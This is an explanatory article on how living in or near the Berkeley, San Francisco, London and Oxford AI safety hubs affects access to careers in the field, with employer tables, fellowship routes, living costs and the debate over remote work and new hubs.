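# Living near Berkeley, San Francisco, London or Oxford and access to AI safety careers

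## The four hubs and the usual routes into AI safety work

AI safety is research, policy and support work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field is small, and a large part of it is in Berkeley and San Francisco, in California's San Francisco Bay Area, and in London and Oxford, in England. Each of these four cities is a hub, meaning a city or metropolitan area where many AI safety employers, funders, offices and researchers are close together. For some purposes the whole Bay Area counts as one hub, since the commuter train between Berkeley and San Francisco takes about half an hour. Whether someone has to live in a hub to enter the field depends on the work, who pays for it and what each city offers, which varies a good deal among the four.

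### The work and who pays for it

Technical safety researchers study the AI systems themselves. Some do interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Others run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, or design controls, which are safeguards meant to hold even when the model tries to get around them. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, recently compared open models, whose files anyone can download, with leading companies' closed models on cyber tasks. Two of the newest open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

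Policy researchers, whose subject the field usually calls AI governance, work on what governments and companies should do about such findings. In a 2025 publication from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Luca Righetti estimated the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic (GovAI, 2026). Under Righetti's assumptions about how much AI might help such a person, the annual probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Outside research, the field also employs operations staff, programme managers, event organisers and fundraisers. GovAI describes the demand for them as urgent.

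AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and British taxpayers pay for the AI Security Institute, which also makes grants. Nonprofits rely mostly on philanthropy. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, and its donors included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a large funder of the field. It has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Much of the field's staff and money has come from EA.

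*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents work on AI safety, 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones, up from 400 in 2022. It covers organisations found with the help of an AI research tool and estimates each one's staff from its website. Readers at two of the organisations disputed their entries. One, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, said the group had 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed, and that the list left out Chinese groups and many academics. The other, at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The errors run both ways, though the Berkeley reader expected undercounting to dominate. The figure is best taken as a rough count of staff at organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety.

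### How the hubs formed

The roles of the Bay Area and Oxford in AI safety both date to 2005. That February, the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and concerned with smarter-than-human AI, moved to the Bay Area, according to the LessWrong wiki. It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and settled in Berkeley. LessWrong is the online forum of the rationalist community, a loose group of people interested in clearer reasoning, many of whom worried about AI early.

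Other organisations followed. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Coefficient Giving grew out of, completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people in and around EA, arrived in 2016 and left for the UK in 2019.

Some of the people who came also lived together in group houses, which are homes shared by members of the same professional or intellectual community. In Berkeley, a number of rationalists settled along Ward Street. Before the pandemic led many residents to move, a notice on LessWrong offered a three-bedroom house there for $4,100 a month. The poster hoped for tenants close to the community, "so that as many people as possible can live near each other".

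Oxford's start as a hub came from a 2005 donation of more than £70 million by the entrepreneur James Martin, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of the money funded the new Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI began in an ugly office block with enough money for a few people for three years. Bostrom and an early recruit, Anders Sandberg, lodged in the home of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, which was something like a group house, with changing tenants and Bostrom collecting the rent.

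FHI became a way into the field. It ran a scheme for research scholars, doctoral scholarships and a summer programme for undergraduates, and several people who passed through it later joined AI companies, including Jan Leike, who led alignment work (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Oxford was training people for jobs in California well before London had many AI safety jobs outside one company.

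That company was DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 and now part of Google. In 2023 the British government set up what became the AI Security Institute, and most of London's specialised nonprofits were founded around the same time.

### The four cities in 2025 and 2026

The table lists main employers in each city. The staff numbers are the 2025 estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* for technical and policy staff combined. They cover each organisation's safety staff at all locations, so the company figures include people in other cities.

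| City | Employer | Kind | Founded | Safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | MIRI | Nonprofit, now advocacy | 2000 | 5 |
| Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI | University group | 2016 | 10 |
| Berkeley | Redwood Research | Nonprofit, AI control | 2021 | 10 |
| Berkeley | Constellation | Research centre | 2021 | 18 |
| Berkeley | FAR.AI | Nonprofit, technical research | 2022 | 15 |
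| Berkeley | METR | Nonprofit, evaluations | 2023 | 31 |
| San Francisco | OpenAI | AI company | 2015 | 25 |
| San Francisco | Anthropic | AI company | 2021 | 40 |
| San Francisco | Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit, research and advocacy | 2022 | 10 |
| San Francisco | Goodfire | Interpretability company | 2024 | 29 |
| London | Google DeepMind | AI company | 2010 | 40 |
| London | GovAI | Nonprofit, governance | 2018 | 40 |
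| London | AI Security Institute | Government | 2023 | 75 |
| London | Apollo Research | Evaluations | 2023 | 19 |
| London | London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) | Charity, shared office | 2023 | 10 |
| Oxford | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | University group | – | – |
| Oxford | Institute for Ethics in AI | University group | – | – |
| Oxford | Forethought | Nonprofit research | 2018 | 8 |

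Berkeley is the main hub for small nonprofits. Many have a few dozen staff at most, and some share offices. Constellation, for example, hosts organisations, individual researchers and fellowships. Academic researchers work at the University of California's campus. MIRI, which came first, no longer offers many research jobs. According to the 2025 count, its technical work ended in 2024 and it has five people working on advocacy.

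OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a safety researcher who wants to work on the most capable models at the companies that build them will find many of the jobs there. The city also attracts the British government's AI Security Institute, which explained in *Announcing our San Francisco office* that a base there would help it hire, work with its American counterpart and stay in touch with the wider research community.

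London has the widest mix of employers, with a leading AI company, a government body and several nonprofits. The government body, the AI Security Institute, is the largest entry in the table. Its director described its staff as experts "drawn from around the world" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), but the jobs are in London. In October 2026 the institute was advertising there for an engineering lead, a senior software engineer on chemical and biological risks, and a lead for work on the risks of AI agents.

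American AI companies are also growing in London. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had taken space for 800 people, roughly four times its London headcount at the time, and that OpenAI had opened its first permanent UK office. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. The 2026 total had passed 700,000 by the end of June, according to *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand* (Koopman, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of AI firms, and most of the desks will go to engineers and sales staff who don't work on safety. But if the companies put even a small share of their safety jobs in the new offices, Londoners will have less reason to move to California than they did a few years ago.

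### Oxford after the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford has changed the most. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after more than three years of decline. The university stopped it from hiring in late 2020 and also restricted its fundraising. The hiring freeze eased only occasionally, through negotiation, and by June 2022 headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded that August that it did not consider him a racist.

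Accounts of the closure differ. Former staff told Ough that the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had held it back with rules; they once counted 308 emails spent trying to get one small grant paid into its account. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another former staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university told Bostrom it was closing the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and it denied any connection with the email. Whoever was more at fault, much of Oxford's position as a hub depended on the goodwill of one faculty, which donors' money could not replace.

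The other large loss was GovAI. It began inside FHI and became independent after the university refused to let GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, also hold a post at DeepMind. It stayed in Oxford for some years, then moved its UK office to King's Cross in central London in April 2025, where it wanted to be "a central node in the field of AI governance". The new office is in the same part of London as Google's new building and the space Anthropic has taken. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from around 30 at the start of the year, and ran its first fellowship in Washington, DC, that autumn.

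The AI safety work that remains in Oxford is mostly academic. The main group is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, part of a school also founded with James Martin's money. In its November 2025 newsletter, the group welcomed seven new doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers and announced an additional office (AIGI, 2025). Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior figures, now works there. The university's Institute for Ethics in AI, which covers much broader questions about AI in work, health care and democracy, has moved into the new Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. Oxford is still an excellent place to do a doctorate in technical AI governance, but the employers for most other jobs in the field are now about an hour away by train.

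### How many people live in the hubs

No public source reliably counts AI safety workers by city, so the usual substitute is a survey of the EA movement. *EA Survey 2024* (Elsey and Moss) found that 6.7% of respondents lived in London and 5.7% in the Bay Area, followed by Washington, DC (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). A majority lived outside the major hubs.

Engagement was less evenly spread. In Oxford 72% of respondents placed themselves in the top tier of engagement with the movement, compared with 49% in London and 51% in Washington. Factors other than the effect of living in Oxford could explain the gap. In earlier rounds the top option on the scale gave working for an EA-aligned organisation as an example of high engagement, so a small city with several such employers would score high almost automatically. People may also have moved to Oxford because they were already committed. The figure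 also dates from before GovAI left Oxford.

The larger problem is that the survey samples the EA movement rather than people who work on AI safety. Many respondents are students or work on global poverty or animal welfare, and many AI safety researchers have no connection with EA. Turnout also depends on how hard local organisers push people to take part, so Elsey and Moss advise against treating changes over the years as growth or decline in a city's EA community.

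The table's fifteen employers in the Bay Area and London account for about 380 people, or roughly a third of the estimated 1,100, but only an eighth of the survey's respondents live in those two areas. This calculation is crude because it counts all of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety staff in the companies' home cities, wherever they work, and leaves out the smaller local organisations. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that AI safety jobs are a good deal more geographically concentrated than the movement that supplies many of the applicants. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt in spring 2026 to find the headcount and spending of every organisation in the field for MATS, which runs a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. The findings were to appear in a formal MATS report, so better numbers may be available soon.

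### From a first course to a job

There is no single qualification for AI safety work. Experienced engineers and civil servants sometimes go straight into a job. Newcomers more often take a course, then a fellowship, and then look for a job or a grant for independent research. Location matters more at some of these steps than at others.

Location matters least for courses, because many are online. GovAI's Policy Program, for example, is a twelve-week, part-time remote course with workshops and seminars, which sixteen people completed in 2025. Some courses do require attending in person. In 2025, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin initiative taught a new course on AI safety and alignment in Oxford's engineering department, and it drew a larger audience than expected.

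A fellowship, the most selective stage of the route, is a funded programme of weeks or months in which newcomers do research, usually under a mentor. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number. It hosted 81 seasonal fellows by one count in its annual report and 74 by another, so on either count it took fewer than one applicant in 200.

Candidates do not have to travel for the selection process. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes three rounds for the London fellowship that runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027: a written application with a short reasoning test, a paid remote work test, and a remote interview with reference checks. The formal process is the same for a candidate in Lagos as for one in Camden, but the Londoner may have heard about the programme earlier, had help with the application from someone who had been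 through it, or have a referee whom the selectors know. How much these advantages matter is an empirical question that the formal rules cannot settle.

During the fellowship, fellows must work full time in the London office. They receive a salary of £12,000, support for travel to the city, a desk and lunch on weekdays. GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa, and it sometimes makes exceptions for senior people. Each fellow has a supervisor and spends part of the time meeting researchers and discussing possible next jobs with GovAI's staff and network. GovAI now also runs a parallel track for people who do not want to do research. Outside organisations propose some of that track's projects, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. In summer 2026 these organisations included FAR.AI, the Oxford Martin initiative, the AI Security Institute and a think tank called the Centre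 for Long-Term Resilience. A fellow on that track may therefore spend three months working for a possible future employer.

A year after finishing, about 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance, which is a high rate. Most of the others are in graduate study, temporary roles or other fields, including other areas of AI safety. But GovAI chose its fellows from a very large pool, and many of them would presumably have done well without three months in London, so the 60% probably reflects who got in as well as what the programme did for them. The same selection effect complicates nearly every figure about hubs.

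After the fellowship, some fellows take a job, often in a hub. Some 2025 graduates, for example, joined the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some fellows take another temporary position, such as the one-year posts that GovAI offers to research scholars, a few of whom then join its permanent staff. Others apply for a grant, which can in principle pay for research done anywhere and so is the only one of these outcomes that need not tie a person to a city. But the applicant still has to persuade a funder, who may ask for the opinion of a supervisor the applicant met in London or Berkeley. Fellows from abroad have a more immediate problem, because their three-month visa runs out at about the time the job search begins.

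## The case for living near a hub

People who recommend living near a hub think that much of what leads to a job, a mentor or a grant comes from being around people who already work in the field. In their view, a fellow who goes home when a three-month visa runs out loses something important, even though the fellow can still apply for jobs from there.

In comments on the EA Forum, Andy Jones, an early engineer at Anthropic, regretted not moving to London and San Francisco sooner. Jones wrote that the cost of living was "dwarfed by access to capital" and to the "Schelling points of the global community", places where people gather because each expects the others to be there. Jones had worked as a quantitative trader and a machine learning researcher, and admitted that this made the perspective "particularly skewed". Both jobs pay well in expensive cities, and someone living on a research grant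 would find the rent harder to afford.

One reader of the 2026 post *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* replied that frugal people can save at most what they spend, while moving to the "boomtown for their field" (Berkeley or London, for AI safety) might multiply their earnings or impact by ten or more. The reader called this a toy model, and the factor of ten is an assumption.

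LessWrong users discussed the case for living near a hub at length in 2020 and 2021. The pandemic had scattered Berkeley's rationalists, and mingyuan (2020), in *The rationalist community's location problem*, asked where they should settle next. The answers, and later accounts from people hiring and looking for work, suggest five ways a hub might help.

### Hearing of openings early

In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025) guessed that employers fill 30–50% of paid EA and AI safety roles without an ordinary open hiring round. Conor Barnes, commenting on the post, had the same impression but thought the share depended heavily on seniority, with more than 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior hires made without a public posting. Both estimates are impressions rather than counts.

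Organisations skip the advertisement partly to save time, since an open round can involve several interviews, paid work tests and a trial lasting days. Suppose a small evaluations group in Berkeley needs someone for a two-month project. The manager mentions it over lunch in a shared office, and someone at the table is free. The manager offers them a small contract, likes the work and then offers them a job. According to gergo, similar hires happen after conferences, and volunteer work sometimes turns into paid work. People could also hear this way about a funder's new interest or a researcher with room for another mentee.

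Someone living elsewhere can follow the newsletters and job boards, but needs a friend on the inside to pass on the rest. Gergo advises attending EA conferences and, for people who already know the field well enough, flying in a week early to work from a local office such as LISA's. If Barnes is roughly right, newcomers have less to worry about than senior professionals, because about four in five junior jobs are advertised publicly, where someone in Leeds can see them as soon as someone in London.

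### A recommendation the employer trusts

Ben West, who hires for generalist roles, has explained why an employer might prefer to ask friends rather than advertise. In AI safety, generalists are people whose skills lie outside research and policy, for example in operations or design. Replying to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), West wrote that it is hard to advertise for highly skilled generalists, because the word "senior" puts off talented young people and asking for the "highly skilled" mostly tests how confident applicants are. One way round this is to ask people whose standards West already knows, which "is good but means I don't hire from outside my circle".

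Living nearby helps a person get inside such a circle. If they work a few desks from an established researcher, the researcher can see over several months whether they finish things and how they take criticism. When an employer asks for names, the researcher can suggest this person, putting some of their own reputation at risk. A funder considering a grant or a mentor choosing between two applicants may also ask the researcher about them. A weekend visit is long enough for an introduction, but the researcher needs repeated contact to give a useful recommendation. Constellation advertises that it operates continuously, unlike a conference, so trust has time to develop.

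Six months of remote collaboration might earn an equally strong recommendation from the researcher, and public work can sometimes replace a recommendation. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, an Apollo Research employee argued that a social network "helps a bit" but does not make up for weak skills, and advised applicants to do the kind of work the job involves and publish the code. The employee called hiring "fairly meritocratic overall", but also mentioned often knowing the person who had got the offer instead. This could equally be because connections help people get jobs or because people good enough to get the jobs become well connected.

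Programmers can publish their work more easily than most generalists can. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent about six months on unpaid work, redesigning a page for one AI safety organisation and a whole site for another. Marais got some promising leads but no confirmed contract. Marais had also attended local EA events and a large conference in London, so isolation was probably not the only problem.

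### Learning judgement that nobody writes down

Research judgement means knowing which question is worth a month's work, when to abandon an experiment and which surprising result is probably a bug. It is hard to teach from a book. Jones reported that even for software engineering, several engineers in AI safety had seriously tried and failed to define what made someone great at it. Anthropic was looking for "tacit, hard-to-specify skills", which a candidate can't learn by working through a list.

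Living near a hub should help newcomers get feedback on their ideas faster. A newcomer can describe a half-formed idea to an experienced researcher in person and hear why it will probably fail. After enough of these conversations, the newcomer can predict the objections and bring a better project to a potential mentor or a better proposal to a funder. Each exchange might take days by email, and people hesitate to bother a busy stranger with an unfinished idea. One person quoted in AI Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area* thought that what rationalists discussed in person had "far outstripped" what they had published in blog posts. Raemon, a participant in the 2020 discussion, added that the Bay Area had more mentors than other places, though still not enough for everyone who might come.

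Another participant, though, spent two months among scholars of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) without feeling that they had taught much that was new. The participant argued that people develop expertise only where they get repeated, objective feedback, which some parts of AI safety might provide but the study of existential risk in general doesn't. If so, people should learn most from being in a hub when they do experimental work. But gergo expects familiarity with the field's ideas and people to matter less in hiring for experimental work than for strategy, fundraising and management. Both could be right, because time in a hub might help someone get hired in strategy without making them much better at the job.

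A person learning the same things remotely needs a supervisor who will look at unfinished work often, preferably one who works similar hours. In its early days, Anthropic wanted staff to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. Jones conceded that the company lost some talent as a result and thought the cultural benefits had outweighed that loss so far, but also said time zones caused most of the friction with remote colleagues. If so, a researcher in Vancouver would lose much less by working remotely than one in Melbourne.

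### Meeting collaborators by chance

The best-known example is LessWrong 2.0, the relaunched version of the forum. Oliver Habryka, who started it, thought it very unlikely that he would have done so if he hadn't known his colleague Vaniver socially. mingyuan (2020), in *Location Discussion Takeaways*, reported this as evidence for staying in Berkeley. Habryka had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clearer thinking, were there. mingyuan suspected that other projects had begun in a similar way but felt confident telling only this story.

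By his own account, Vaniver laid the groundwork for the site's revival while living in Austin, Texas, and stayed interested partly because of the reunions and winter gatherings he flew to. He moved in October 2016 to work for MIRI, and he recalled Habryka settling on the project at a New Year's house party a couple of months later. Living in the same city as Habryka and the other people with a stake in the site made the work much easier, but he was unsure whether video calls would have been enough. Occasional visits had led to the job, and only the party and joint project that followed depended on living there.

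Shared offices are meant to produce more such meetings. A visitor to Constellation deliberately sat at different tables, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). The organisations there included Redwood Research and Eleos AI, which studies how people should treat AI systems that might become sentient.

It is hard to meet people by chance from a distance. A group-house resident argued in the 2020 discussion that people who have to schedule every conversation have fewer of them, and talk only to people they already know about. Another participant at first thought remote networking would be enough, then decided that "in practice that just doesn't really happen". The nearest substitute is to fly in for gatherings, as Vaniver did from Austin. A commenter on the 2026 post, who has alternated between expensive hubs and a city with two other EAs, thinks that a few conferences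 a year and some initiative online bring most of the networking benefit.

### Changing employer without moving home

People change jobs often in a field of small, grant-funded organisations. Habryka and mingyuan had each worked at four rationalist or EA organisations by 2020, which mingyuan thought was possible only because the local community was large. When MIRI ended its technical work in 2024, Berkeley had at least five other safety employers. A researcher living there could hear about openings from former colleagues and take a new job without moving house, leaving friends or changing a child's school.

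Living near a hub helps even before anything goes wrong, because people accept a risky job more readily when failure would hurt them less. Adam Scholl, whom mingyuan quoted, applied this to ordinary employers too, saying that the Bay Area's many well-paid programming jobs give people "more lines of retreat" than they would find elsewhere. MIRI was then considering a move to rural New Hampshire, and mingyuan worried that employees there would have nothing but MIRI and might be frightened even to think of leaving. mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could name only five who might follow MIRI there.

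A remote worker can also change employers without moving, but only to one that hires remotely. According to *There should be more AI safety hubs*, many jobs in the field require or heavily favour relocation. Savings can provide some of the same security. One commenter on the 2026 post moved to Paraguay, saved 80–90% of their earnings and used consulting profits to start an organisation called Sentinel, but thought that living in the United States might have led to more impact in the end.

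### Who gives this advice

mingyuan had written as early as 2018 that "moving to the Bay is one of the best things a person can do" about existential risk. There was a little data behind the belief. According to AI Alignment Forum, CFAR's 2017 impact report found that having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had risen. But the selection effect that clouds the success rate of GovAI's former fellows could explain this too, and some of those who moved may have had a job waiting.

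Personal testimony has the same weakness. Jones found work at Anthropic, Habryka relaunched LessWrong and mingyuan worked at four organisations, so moving worked for all three. Someone who spent a year in Berkeley without finding a job has less reason to write about it. *Do you love Berkeley or do you just love Lighthaven* (Lighthaven is an event venue in Berkeley) describes a less happy case, in which a man moves to Berkeley after some wonderful events and discovers that half the people he met live in other cities or abroad.

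An account from someone who left a hub is perhaps more informative. After six months in Oxford and four years in London, one commenter on the 2026 post moved home to Melbourne and suspects "a large drop in impact", despite attending one or two conferences a year. The commenter has noticed a dramatic difference in the depth of connections and in watercooler conversations. But Melbourne has an awkward time zone and far fewer jobs open to its residents. The commenter thought living outside a hub but in the same country as the employers would do less damage.

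### The person's prospects and the field's output

Advice to move often conflates the claim that moving helps the person's career with the claim that it helps the field get more done. Jones mainly made the first claim. The blogger Scott Alexander made the second in the 2020 discussion. He wrote that the Bay Area was "a terrible place to live in many ways" and that a community choosing for its members' happiness would go elsewhere, but that MIRI could lure a top programmer there more easily than to Montevideo or Blackpool. mingyuan disliked living in the Bay Area and would have preferred Oxford, but recommended that everyone stay, for fear that the community would not survive a move.

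*Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, written by someone not eager to relocate, drew a blunter argument for moving. The respondent thought that "the single most consequential events in the history of human civilization" were at stake, and that this should outweigh most people's reluctance to live in a particular place. This argument about duty has some force, but it gives no reason to expect a job after moving.

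Early news and personal recommendations help whoever receives them. But with more than 200 applications for each GovAI fellowship place, they may mostly decide which of several good candidates gets in. This benefits the field if it helps selectors choose better or faster, but harms it if the best candidate was outside their circle. The case that shared judgement and chance meetings benefit the field is stronger, because they can lead to research and organisations that would not otherwise exist. Some organisations have themselves moved towards the hubs, including Pivotal Research, which went to London. Even *There should be more AI safety hubs*, which argues for spreading out, concedes that concentration might be so valuable that drawing people away from the Bay Area, London or Washington would do more harm than good.

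One commenter on *Location Discussion Takeaways* thought the community got more done by concentrating but would recruit better if it spread out, with a healthy group near every major university. An organiser who leaves such a group for Berkeley may well find a better job there but leave nobody to recruit new people.

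## The case against concentrating the field in a few cities

Organisers outside the hubs have complained for years about losing their best people to Berkeley. A participant in *One hub or many*, a LessWrong discussion that followed the Berkeley rationalists' debate about relocating, described would-be hubs that got much worse or disappeared after such people left. Newcomers in those cities then had to move to California for conversations they might have had in a decent local group.

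Some critics of concentration want employers to hire remotely, so that a researcher in Denver can work from home for a nonprofit in Berkeley. Others want more hubs, with shared offices and eventually employers in cities that now have neither. Remote work would help someone in a town with no other AI safety researcher, whereas a new hub would help only people who live near it or can move there.

### People who cannot move

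In *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, a would-be alignment researcher who wanted remote jobs to exist wrote that the field might be missing people who can't easily move. Some have children, a mortgage or elderly parents. Others have little money, or a background that would make it hard to find another job if the move failed. The writer expected many of them to come from poorer families.

The writer also suggested why employers might not notice the loss. Employers look for earlier research in the field and signs of prestige, such as a degree from a famous university. People who can't move have little reason to spend evenings on alignment research when the jobs are in California, so they have nothing to show an employer. This is plausible, but the writer admitted to not knowing how many such people there are or how talented they are. The complaint about jobs was fair at the time. Around March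 2023, a respondent on *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* checked the 80,000 Hours job board and found that 61 of 112 AI safety and policy roles were in San Francisco and 16 were in London. The other 35 were remote or elsewhere.

*There should be more AI safety hubs* makes a similar point about mid-career professionals, who can't move as easily as recent graduates, however much they care about the work. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 post, argues that the field suffers from losing them because it is short of people for communications, operations and management, and they have done those jobs for years. But to do a fellowship, they have to quit their jobs, take a large pay cut and spend about three months in a program that may not lead to a job.

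One reader replied that such obstacles might be useful because they select for commitment, but conceded that family ties would stop some people however committed they were. A mildly enthusiastic 23-year-old with no dependants can move, while a 45-year-old who looks after a parent may be unable to, despite caring more. If the stakes justify asking people to leave home, they also justify asking employers to accept some awkward video calls with a good candidate who can't.

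### Remote work

Remote work would reach these people without an office in every city. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?* pointed out that a field of 300 alignment researchers could support organisations in only a few cities, and that depending on the one employer in town is risky. The writer thought that people who refuse to move for a junior job might later move for a more secure senior one. Many newcomers now have to move for a short fellowship, when they have the least security.

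Some employers already hire remotely. Epoch AI's *Engineering Lead, Benchmarking* advertises a fully remote job at $200,000–$300,000 a year at an institute that studies trends in AI, so remote jobs aren't always junior. According to Jones, even Anthropic in its early days only slightly preferred people who could be on site full time, and a candidate's promise could easily outweigh that preference.

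The best evidence against relying on remote work comes from outside AI safety. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. Teams spread across cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place, whatever the field, period or team size. Members of the scattered teams collaborated mostly on late-stage, technical tasks, which rely on knowledge that people can write down.

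This is a bigger concern for a nonprofit that hopes to invent a new approach to alignment with staff in six cities than for a group that runs established tests on new models. The study also compares only existing teams, so it doesn't show what happens when the alternative to hiring a remote colleague is leaving the job unfilled. GovAI has so many applicants that it can easily find someone good who will come to London, but an organisation that needs an experienced manager may not find one who is willing to move.

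### The cost of expensive cities

Remote workers can also live somewhere cheap. In *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, matthes describes buying a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield, about two hours from London by train, for £70,000, and estimates that housing in London costs three to six times as much. Someone with low living costs can search longer for the right job, retrain or start an organisation that may fail, and can live longer on a fixed research grant. matthes thinks most people overestimate the benefits of living in a hub, especially after the first one to three months. Many of matthes's friends in hubs work from home most days and go to at most two EA events a month.

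Several readers disagreed. Lorenzo Buonanno pointed out that this still means 10–20 events a year. He also expected most people to earn enough extra in an expensive city to cover the rent, except in fields with low, capped pay. Zach Stein-Perlman thought living costs were usually small compared with the gains in productivity and information, but offered no argument. Henry Stanley doubted that many people have a job they can do from anywhere.

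Another reader, Jo, was spending a few months in San Francisco and estimated that living there cost about $1,100 a month more than living outside a hub in Europe. That is about $13,000 a year. More than half of the extra cost was membership of a shared office. Jo kept the rest down by sleeping in a very cheap shared flat and eating beans, protein powder and the office's leftovers, and thought the difference would be much larger for people who want a family or a permanent home.

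matthes makes exceptions for people early in their careers and for those who benefit from hearing a local community's rumours sooner, such as some people in AI safety. The argument is therefore weakest for a newcomer to AI safety and strongest for an established researcher with children.

### Building more hubs

*There should be more AI safety hubs* proposes a shared office in each new city to grow the field there. It would house new organisations, independent researchers, students and people who work remotely for employers elsewhere. The candidates include Seattle, Dallas, Denver and Montreal. Toronto already has such an office, and its full-time AI safety workers are mostly independent or work remotely for nonprofits, according to *Announcing Trajectory Labs*.

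*AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, a proposal from the founder of a hub in Lisbon, reports that Africa has only seven AI safety communities, fewer than the Netherlands, and that South Korea has none, although Samsung and SK Hynix are important suppliers to the AI industry. The founder argues that many people in such places lack the money to move, or a passport that would let them stay long in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

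*There should be more AI safety hubs* lists four objections to its own plan. One is that capable founders could spend their time on something else. In response, the Lisbon founder proposes sending an experienced founder to a city for three to six months to set up a hub with a paid local owner, then on to the next city. A critic replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that existing advisers could expand their help. The founders of the Lisbon and Singapore hubs came from elsewhere and found local partners, but two successes don't show how many attempts would fail. The Lisbon founder would be satisfied if half the hubs survived.

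Another objection is that a city needs an office to build a community but can't justify the office until it has a community. In *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*, Topaz and Covarrubias (2025) dealt with this by asking people to register their interest before anyone signed a lease. This works best where many potential members already live. A reader of *There should be more AI safety hubs* thought Boston was long overdue for a hub but Seattle should wait for more momentum.

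Hubs are also expensive, though the post says that money isn't generally what holds AI safety back. If so, high rents are a weaker argument against concentration, because a funder who can afford an office in Denver could instead pay researchers enough to live in Berkeley. Higher pay is less help to someone whose spouse has a good job in Denver.

The post does not really answer its remaining objection, that spreading out could forfeit the gains of being together. The findings of Lin and colleagues are weaker evidence against new hubs than against remote work, since people in a Denver office would still sit near each other. But they would be far from most funders and other organisations, and how much the field loses depends on whom the office attracts.

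Suppose, for illustration, that everyone outside the main hubs gets 30% less done. The field then loses 0.3 of a worker for each person who chooses Denver over Berkeley, and gains 0.7 for each person who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. A Denver hub does more good than harm if it brings in more than three newcomers for every seven people it diverts. This leaves out any loss to the colleagues those people would have had in Berkeley. Still, a hub full of people with mortgages, few of whom would ever have moved, should easily exceed that ratio, while one that mainly attracts graduates who were about to leave for California might not.

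### The East Coast proposal

A 2022 proposal supported having a centre for EA in the United States, but placed it between Boston and Washington rather than in the Bay Area. The East Coast had more leading universities to recruit from, biosecurity work in Boston and Baltimore, and the federal government in Washington. Flights to London took about eight hours from New York and eleven from San Francisco. New organisations and programmes would go east, while existing ones could stay. But the proposal kept the Bay Area as the centre for people working on AI, so it made a better case for moving EA than for moving AI safety. It also acknowledged that New York was the more expensive place to live.

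Critics replied that a new organisation in Boston would give up being near funders and other organisations, and that if the established ones moved together, each would lose weeks or months of work. One critic suggested that any two people in a hub should be able to meet every week. Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart for that, so the East Coast would be three smaller hubs.

The proposal is strongest for policy. Even the reader who told matthes that people should move to their field's boomtown named Washington as the one for governance. New York also now has an AI safety workspace, Collider, which hosted BlueDot Impact's *State of AI Safety 2026*, an evening of talks and discussion.

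### Groupthink

*There should be more AI safety hubs* also argues that concentration makes people think alike. It says that British and Bay Area researchers already have different priorities and that debates between them improve both groups' work, but it gives no example.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that a few ideas can come to dominate the field because funders and researchers work in the same few buildings, and many also live with or date each other. One example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academic language researchers complained that newcomers to the subject kept rediscovering existing methods. But people in this group can evidently criticise it, since Hendrycks's centre is in San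 Francisco and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

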